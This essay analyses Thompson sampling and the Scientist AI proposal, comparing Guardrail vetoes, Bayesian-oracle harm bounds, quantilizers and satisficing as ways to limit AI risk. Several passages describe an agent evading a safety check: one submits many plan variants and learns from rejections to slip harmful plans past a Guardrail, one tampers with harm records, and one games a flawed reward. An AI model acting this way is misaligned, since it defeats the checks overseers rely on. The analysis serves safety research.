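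Thompson sampling as a whole behaves more like the agent. If someone swapped the wires behind the two levers before the first round, the learner would still come to pull whichever lever produced more successes, because it updates on the results of its choices. The posterior sampler inside it would still draw hypotheses according to their probability given the data, not according to how many successes they lead to. This supports the designers' claim that a component can lack a goal even when the system around it pursues one. It also supports the critics' practical point, since turning the chess classifier into a player takes only a line of code.

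A longer critique is about questions that ask for a plan. If someone asks how to cure cancer, an honest answer might be to build an AI agent and have it find a cure. Even if that answer is correct and the Predictor has no goal of getting such an agent built, following it would bring back the danger that Scientist AI was supposed to avoid. The optimization is again in the question, which selects for plans that work, regardless of the risks of carrying them out.

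The same critique argues that a system that never acts will be a poor scientist. Correlations in existing data often have several possible causal explanations, and the usual way to choose between them is an experiment. A laboratory whose AI can experiment would therefore overtake one whose AI can't. A passive system could still learn something about causes, because causes come before their effects, people's descriptions of causes are usually informative, and the training data would include the results of other people's experiments. But this argument is a good reason to expect that users of Scientist AI will want it to choose experiments.

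Another critique accepts, for the sake of argument, that an ideal Predictor would be safe. It points out that such a Predictor could still be a key component of an unsafe agent, or make malicious people much more effective. The designers acknowledge both dangers.

Bengio and colleagues separate the component that acts from the one that has to stay honest, in reply to the general worry that competitive AI has to be active. People can put any agency the system needs into the Scaffold, where its goals are written down. The whole system can still search the web or query databases with a non-agentic Predictor. Every choice the Scaffold makes must follow explicit, audited criteria, such as accuracy on fixed test data or a lower predicted risk of harm.

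This is a good answer to the worry about hidden goals. If a Scaffold seeks profit, an auditor can find that out by reading it, whereas a goal that has formed inside a neural network is much harder to find. But explicit rules can also maximize, as "choose the plan with the most predicted recoveries" and "choose the plan with the most predicted profit" both do. The requirement does not exclude predicted benefit as a criterion, although it is not among the paper's examples of acceptable criteria.

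Auditors would have to read the questions as well as the code. In the example with 67 questions, the program looks harmless because it submits queries and draws random digits, but the whole objective is in the wording of the questions, in a phrase such as "the plan with the highest profit". Checking the questions by hand is manageable if people write them in advance, but would be impractical if another AI model writes thousands of them while the system is running.

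### Do the three routes contain an optimizer?

An optimizer in the Thompson sampling sense needs something that acts as a reward, a step that selects actions with high rewards, and a feedback loop that uses results to improve later choices. The Guardrail, the experiment generator and the plan-executing Scaffold differ in how many of these parts they have.

| Route | What acts as the reward? | Is there a maximizing step? | Is there a feedback loop? |
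|---|---|---|---|
| Guardrail | Avoiding a named harm | No, it applies a threshold | Not in itself |
| Experiment generator | Information gain | A soft one | Yes, if people run the experiments and return the results |
| Plan-executing Scaffold | The goal in its instructions | Yes, in its code or its questions | Yes |

The Guardrail has a preference for avoiding harm, and Bengio and colleagues call it intentionally sensitive to consequences. But it only compares each proposal with a threshold. It doesn't search for the safest action, and it treats all proposals that pass as equally acceptable, even if some are much safer than others. Its influence on what the system does is small if it passes 99 proposals in 100 and large if it passes only one in a thousand, but in both cases the proposals come from elsewhere.

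The greater danger is an agent that optimizes its proposals to get past the Guardrail. Suppose the Guardrail wrongly passes one in a thousand dangerous proposals, and that these errors are independent. An agent that submits a thousand variations of a dangerous plan has a 63% chance of getting at least one through, and with 5,000 variations the chance is over 99%. Each rejection also gives the agent feedback, which it could use to find plans that the Guardrail wrongly passes faster than by guessing. The agent and the Guardrail together then optimize for plans that pass, even though the Guardrail has no maximizing step.

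The definition of harm would come under the same pressure. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that defining harm well enough to withstand optimization "would, on its own, arguably already solve the alignment problem". They say their definition doesn't have to be perfect, because it affects only the Guardrail and the safety analysis. That is reasonable if the Guardrail is checking answers from a Predictor with no goal, but less so if a capable agent is looking for harmful plans that the definition fails to cover.

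The experiment generator scores experiments by how informative they are and tends to propose those with high scores. If people carry out the experiments and return the results, it also has a feedback loop. Reversing the score would make it propose the least informative experiments it could find. By these standards it is an optimizer, but it optimizes for knowledge instead of money or recoveries.

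Seeking information and optimizing can be hard to separate. INFO-BAX also selects measurements by information gain. Cheng and colleagues note that when it serves an algorithm that finds a function's maximum, INFO-BAX (if computed exactly) becomes predictive entropy search, an established optimization method. Similarly, a generator that seeks information about theories in general is doing open-ended science, but if a laboratory asks it to reduce uncertainty about which molecule binds most strongly to a protein, it is helping to find the strongest binder. Unlike Thompson sampling, it has no reason to keep testing a molecule once that molecule is known to be the best. But the laboratory can then use the molecule, which completes the optimization.

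The 2026 paper sets a similar rule for tools such as searches and simulations. Tool use is acceptable only if it makes the Predictor's answer to the current question more accurate, and a component that learns to choose tools should be rewarded only for improving the Predictor's fit to its training target. Even with this reward, the generator would need a Guardrail. The designers must also keep the generator separate from the Predictor, because training the Predictor on the results of its own actions would break the rule the safety argument relies on.

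**The plan-executing Scaffold** has all three ingredients. Its instructions contain a goal, it selects plans likely to achieve that goal, and it uses the results when it makes the next plan. For the reasons given above, this would still be true if it drew a plan from the Predictor's answer instead of explicitly comparing plans. With an accurate enough Predictor and a problem it can explore safely, such a Scaffold could optimize as well as Thompson sampling does.

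Removing one ingredient helps less than it might seem. Without feedback, the Scaffold can't correct its mistakes, but it can still make a very good plan if the Predictor already has enough information about the problem. Without a maximizing step, the Scaffold might only report the expected results of plans that people have written. If people read ten such reports and pick the most promising plan, they are doing the maximizing. They can choose only from plans they have thought of, but they can take account of things that nobody wrote into the goal. A Scaffold that searches 10<sup>20</sup> plans for the highest score isn't limited to plans people have thought of, but its search takes account of those things only if someone has put them into the instructions or the Guardrail.

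## Is acting on posterior samples milder or safer than maximizing expected reward?

In a single high-stakes decision, Thompson sampling can be far more reckless than maximizing expected reward, though it may sound more cautious because every hypothesis that might be true gets some weight. It picks actions according to how likely they are to be the best, and ignores how much damage they do when they aren't.

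### Four rules for one decision

Suppose a system has to choose between a safe action, which always pays 1, and a risky one. Under a benign hypothesis, which has a posterior probability of 95%, the risky action pays 10. Under a dangerous hypothesis, which has the other 5%, it loses 1,000. Its expected payoff is

$$0.95\times 10+0.05\times(-1000)=-40.5.$$

Thompson sampling draws the benign hypothesis 95% of the time. It then takes the risky action, because under that hypothesis the risky action yields a reward of 10 and the safe action yields 1. A system that maximizes expected reward takes the safe action, because the risky action has an expected reward of −40.5, compared with 1 for the safe action.

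The other two rules are vetoes. One blocks any action whose probability of harm, averaged over the posterior, exceeds a threshold, say 1%. The risky action has a 5% chance of harm, so this veto blocks it. The other veto blocks an action if its chance of harm exceeds a threshold, say 1%, under any plausible hypothesis, where "plausible" might mean having a posterior probability of at least 0.1%. It also blocks the risky action.

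Other numbers separate the three cautious rules:

| Probability of the dangerous hypothesis | Loss if it is true | Thompson sampling takes the risk | Maximizing expected reward | Veto on averaged harm | Veto on the worst plausible hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1,000 | 95% of the time | Refuses | Blocks | Blocks |
| 5% | 100 | 95% of the time | Takes the risk | Blocks | Blocks |
| 0.5% | 1,000 | 99.5% of the time | Takes the risk | Allows | Blocks |
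| 0.05% | 1,000 | 99.95% of the time | Takes the risk | Allows | Allows |

Thompson sampling would take the risk just as often however large the loss were. It can also take worthwhile risks too rarely. If an action gains 1,000 with probability 5% and otherwise loses 10, its expected payoff is +40.5, but Thompson sampling chooses it over the safe action only 5% of the time.

Maximizing expected reward avoids a harm only if the reward counts it. If the designers left the damage out and recorded a payoff of 10 under both hypotheses, the maximizer and the Thompson sampler would both take the risky action every time. The vetoes would still block it if their definition of harm covered the damage. But the vetoes don't take benefits into account, and they can only block actions, so something else has to propose them.

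### When the system can recover from a mistake

The case for Thompson sampling depends on repeated choices. Suppose the system faces the same choice for 100 rounds and can learn which hypothesis is true only by trying the risky action, with one try being enough. A Thompson sampler will almost certainly try it within the first few rounds. If the benign hypothesis is true, the sampler then earns 10 a round. Otherwise it loses 1,000 once and plays safe afterwards. On average it earns about 904 in total, compared with 100 for a system that always plays safe. Its Bayesian regret levels off at about 50, while the cautious system's regret rises by 8.55 every round and exceeds the sampler's in the sixth.

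A maximizer that plans ahead would also take the risk. When six or more rounds remain, the expected gain from finding out exceeds the expected loss, so it tries the risky action immediately.

Now suppose the harm is permanent. If the dangerous hypothesis is true, the first try causes a loss of 1,000 in that round and every later round, whatever the system does. The maximizer that plans ahead now avoids the risky action and earns 100. The Thompson sampler acts as before, because the risky action is still the best one under the benign hypothesis. Its expected total over 100 rounds is about −4,050 and falls with each extra round.

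Sampling a whole environment and planning in it, as PSRL does, would not help here, because the plan would account for permanent harm only in the 5% of cases where the sampled environment contained it.

### Agents that try everything

In the long run, the problem is worse than one bad gamble. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) studies agents that are never reset and cannot rule out any environment that a computer could simulate. It calls an agent asymptotically optimal if, in all of these environments, the agent eventually does as well as anyone could from its current position. Thompson sampling has the weak version of this property, in which the shortfall only has to vanish on average over time.

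Their theorem applies to any event, such as the agent's destruction. With probability one, a weakly asymptotically optimal agent either causes the event or stops having regular opportunities to cause it. An opportunity is a recognizable situation from which some fixed course of action would cause the event with at least some minimum probability. It is regular if it keeps coming up in a positive share of all time steps. Cohen and colleagues describe an agent that can no longer destroy itself as incapacitated. They argue that an advanced agent in the real world would have to lose most of its abilities to reach that state, though they accept that this doesn't apply to a chess program.

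The theorem relies on the No Heaven Assumption, which says that no course of action in the true environment leads to nearly perfect rewards forever. Suppose an agent has tried some course of action 20 times and never tries it again. There is a computable environment that matches everything the agent has seen but gives perfect rewards forever after the 21st try. The agent would do badly in that environment, so it isn't asymptotically optimal. An asymptotically optimal agent therefore has to keep trying everything. If each try has at least a 1% chance of destroying it, its chance of surviving 100 tries is at most 37%, and its chance of surviving 1,000 is at most about 0.004%.

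One of the three researchers wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely, but it bothered him that he could never find out and might be missing something wonderful. An asymptotically optimal agent would have to jump to settle the question.

The theorem gives no timescale, and a Thompson sampler that assigns a heaven a tiny posterior probability will seldom act on it. The theorem also does not apply to learners with a narrow list of hypotheses. The learner in the example above has only two hypotheses, so once it has survived a loss it will never try the risky action again. Scientist AI's prior is meant to be much broader, so an ideal Thompson sampler built on it would probably be exposed to the problem the theorem describes.

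An agent that plans ahead to maximize expected reward can stop exploring. Cohen and colleagues give an example in which one action always pays ½ and another pays nothing until some unknown date, then 1 from that date on. There is a 50% chance that the date never comes. If each step of delay reduces a reward's value by 10%, the second action is worth trying at the start. After a failed attempt at step 100, the probability that the date never comes is about 99%, and the agent never tries the second action again. In a dangerous world, giving up exploration can save the agent, and Cohen and colleagues call it reasonable.

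They propose a compromise called Mentee, an agent that maximizes expected reward most of the time but lets a mentor choose the action when it expects exploration to be informative. In the long run, Mentee does at least as well as its mentor and almost never defers to it. They tested it on a 10 × 10 grid with hidden traps that gave a reward of −30 in every later step. The mentor knew where the traps were and otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee did better on average than its mentor and better than three asymptotically optimal agents, including Thompson sampling, which all explored until they fell into traps. Mentee deferred to the mentor in about 7% of steps. Its exploration is only as safe as its mentor, and it could still walk into a trap while pursuing reward.

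### Trusting the most cautious plausible theory

A veto can keep an agent away from such traps if it recognizes them in advance. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) asks how to get a guarantee from a veto without knowing which theory is true. It compares the posterior to a committee in which one unknown member has the right theory. In a majority vote, the others can overrule that member. Going by the member who predicts the most harm avoids this, but then one member with a far-fetched theory can block everything. The paper proposes listening only to members whose theories are plausible enough.

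They rank the theories by posterior probability. A theory counts as plausible if its probability is at least α times the combined probability of itself and every theory ranked above it. Let δ be the chance of failure that the designers will accept. If α is less than δ times the prior probability of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ, at all times and for all actions,

$$P(\text{harm}\mid\text{true theory})\;\le\;\max_{\text{plausible }\tau}P(\text{harm}\mid\tau).$$

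The proof relies on the fact that evidence seldom counts strongly against the true theory. The probability that the true theory's posterior ever falls below δ times its prior is at most δ. For example, if a drug is weak and the doctors started with even odds, there is at most a 1% chance that their posterior for "weak" will ever drop below 0.5%. The true theory therefore very probably stays on the plausible list, and while it does, the largest estimate on the list can't be lower than the true value.

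This guarantee doesn't require independent observations, so it still holds when an agent's own choices determine what it sees. When observations are independent and come from a fixed source, a simpler rule is to use the harm estimate from the theory with the largest product of posterior probability and predicted harm. After enough data, this estimate is never too low, but the theorem doesn't specify how much is enough.

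Protecting against theories with a low prior requires a small α, which makes the veto block more actions. In the example, the dangerous hypothesis starts at 5%, so α must be below 0.0005 for a 1% chance of failure. The veto would then block the risky action until the probability of the dangerous hypothesis had fallen to about 1 in 2,000, which may be acceptable. But if the true theory could have a prior of 2<sup>−1,000</sup>, α would have to be smaller still, and the list would almost certainly include some theory that predicts disaster from any action. Bengio and colleagues list this overcaution first among their open problems.

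They tested the vetoes on an "exploding bandit" with 10 arms. Each arm has 10 yes-or-no features, some of which raise its average reward, and the agent has to learn which ones. The bandit explodes if a single reward exceeds a set level, so the arms with the highest average reward are also the most dangerous. For up to 25 rounds, the agent chose arms at random but favoured those with higher expected reward. They ran 10,000 episodes for each setting.

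With a very small α, the worst-plausible veto rejected almost every action, so the agent rarely died but earned little. With α close to 1, it rejected few actions and the agent died often. At intermediate values, it performed much like the veto on averaged harm, sometimes doing worse on both deaths and reward and sometimes better on both. The experiment therefore gives no clear reason to prefer the worst-plausible rule in practice. The 1,024 possible combinations of features were all equally likely at first, so the theorem guarantees nothing unless α is below about 0.001, where the veto becomes extremely cautious.

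Even a veto that used the true theory failed to prevent frequent explosions when its threshold was 10%. An agent that takes a 10% risk of death in each of 25 rounds has a 93% chance of dying.

The worst-plausible rule has an advantage if an agent might tamper with the records of harm. Suppose a variable tracks real harm under one theory and recorded harm under another. The two theories make the same predictions until the first tampering, so no earlier data can separate them. With a small enough α, both stay on the plausible list. If tampering is harmful under the first theory, the veto can block the first attempt. A veto on averaged harm would allow that attempt if the first theory had a posterior probability of 0.5% and the threshold were 1%.

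These guarantees assume exact posteriors, and finding the most alarming plausible theory is also a difficult search. Bengio and colleagues suggest training neural networks to approximate the posterior and to do the search, but they leave open how to correct for the networks' errors or stop an agent from learning to exploit those errors. The 2025 Scientist AI proposal draws on both kinds of veto, since its guardrail also raises a warning if harm is plausible under any reasonable interpretation of the safety goals.

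### Is the randomness a form of mild optimization?

Some researchers have looked for agents that pursue a goal without pushing it to extremes. Thompson sampling isn't necessarily such an agent, even though it doesn't always choose the action with the highest expected reward. It chooses the best action under each hypothesis it draws, and that action can be extreme. Its randomness also comes only from the learner's uncertainty. If the reward function has a loophole and exploiting it yields the most reward under every hypothesis, Thompson sampling will exploit it every time.

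Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) designed a method that limits this, called a quantilizer. It starts from a trusted base distribution of actions, such as what people would do in the same situation. It ranks these actions by expected utility and picks one at random from the top fraction q (the top 10% if q = 0.1), keeping their relative probabilities from the base distribution (MIRI, *New paper*, 2015).

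Let D(a) be the probability of action a in the base and Q(a) its probability under the quantilizer. Discarding the lower-ranked actions and rescaling the rest can raise the probability of any action by a factor of at most 1/q. For any cost c(a) that is never negative, it follows that

$$\sum_a Q(a)\,c(a)\;\le\;\frac1q\sum_a D(a)\,c(a).$$

The expected harm is therefore at most 1/q times what it would be if the system imitated the base distribution, even if nobody has specified how to measure that harm.

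An earlier section described a project for which 0.1% of the plans people would write involve cheating, which always works, while honest plans succeed once in 10,000 attempts. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 ranks the cheating plans at the top but picks one of them only 1% of the time. A Thompson sampler would cheat every time if all its hypotheses included these facts. Because the quantilizer rarely cheats, it fails at the project about 99% of the time.

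Sampling a plan on the assumption that it succeeds falls between the two. By Bayes' rule, it can multiply a plan's probability by at most one divided by the overall chance of success. That chance is about 0.11% here, so the factor is about 909, and the share of cheating plans rises to the 91% calculated earlier. This limit provides reasonable safety for an easy goal but weakens as the goal gets harder.

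Thompson sampling has no such limit, because it doesn't use a base. Suppose people in the situation from the first example would take the risky action one time in a thousand. Even if a flawed ranking put that action first, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 would take it at most 1% of the time. Its expected loss under the dangerous hypothesis would be at most 0.5, compared with 47.5 for the Thompson sampler. The Thompson sampler can also choose an action that nobody would ever take. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) restates Taylor's result that if a strategy sometimes takes an action that never appears in the demonstrations, the demonstrations put no limit on how badly it can do by standards that the stated reward leaves out.

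The two methods can be combined. A system could draw a hypothesis, rank the base actions under it, and pick at random from the top 10%. Whatever hypothesis it draws, no action becomes more than ten times as likely as in the base, so the same limit holds on average across hypotheses. This limit comes from the base, not from the posterior sampling.

Quantilizers have problems too. With q = 0.1, a quantilizer could cause disaster 10% of the time if its base does so 1% of the time. Quantilizing each step of a plan separately loosens the limit, so a particular sequence of five actions could become up to 100,000 times as likely as in the base. MIRI acknowledges that quantilizers do badly in repeated games and depend strongly on the choice of base.

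Carey also shows that the quantilizer's guarantee is the best available only when there is a limit on how far the stated reward can underestimate an action's true value. He tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with flawed rewards. In one, a hopping robot earned reward for leaning forward and so learned to fall over. On all three tasks, the quantilizers did better by the true measure than reinforcement learning on the flawed reward. But they clearly beat imitation of the demonstrations only on the hopping task, with q = 0.01, and did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two.

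### Settling for a good enough action

A milder version of Thompson sampling exists, but its purpose is to save time. Russo and colleagues list time-sensitive problems among those that the standard method handles badly. *Satisficing in Time-Sensitive Bandit Learning* (Russo and Van Roy, 2018) gives an example with an enormous number of arms, each with a fixed reward between 0 and 1 that a single try reveals. However good the best arm so far is, some untried arm is almost certainly better, so Thompson sampling keeps trying new ones and gets an average reward of only ½ per round.

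Satisficing Thompson sampling looks for a good enough action, which is easier to find than the best one. In this problem, the target could be the first arm on the list with a reward of at least 0.9. The learner tries the arms in order, finds one after ten tries on average, and stays with it. In general, the designers define a satisficing action for each hypothesis, and the learner chooses each action with the posterior probability that it is the satisficing one, so the method is still a form of probability matching.

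Russo and Van Roy measure the benefit with discounted regret, in which a loss t rounds from now counts γ<sup>t</sup> times as much as a loss today. With infinitely many arms, ordinary Thompson sampling has a discounted regret of 1/(2(1 − γ)). The satisficing version, with a well-chosen standard, has at most 1/√(1 − γ). For γ = 0.99 these are 50 and 10, and for γ = 0.9999 they are 5,000 and 100.

For the general case, write Ã for the satisficing action, R̃ for its expected reward and R\* for that of the best action. The regret is then at most

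$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[R^*-\tilde R]}{1-\gamma}+\sqrt{\frac{\Gamma\, I(\tilde A;\theta)}{1-\gamma^2}}.$$

The first term is the reward lost by settling for less than the best action. The second is the reward lost while finding the satisficing action, where Γ is an information ratio like the one in the earlier regret bound and I(Ã;θ) is the information needed to identify Ã. Identifying the best of a million arms takes 13.8 nats of information, while identifying the first arm with a reward of at least 0.9 takes only about 3.3, no matter how many arms there are.

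Satisficing therefore limits how much the learner tries to find out and how much reward it gives up to do so, but it doesn't limit harm. In the example with the risky action, suppose that any action within 9 points of the best is good enough, and that the learner samples a hypothesis and takes the first such action on its list. Both actions qualify under the benign hypothesis, but only the safe one does under the dangerous hypothesis. The learner always takes the safe action if it comes first on the list, but if the risky action comes first, the learner takes it 95% of the time, as ordinary Thompson sampling does.
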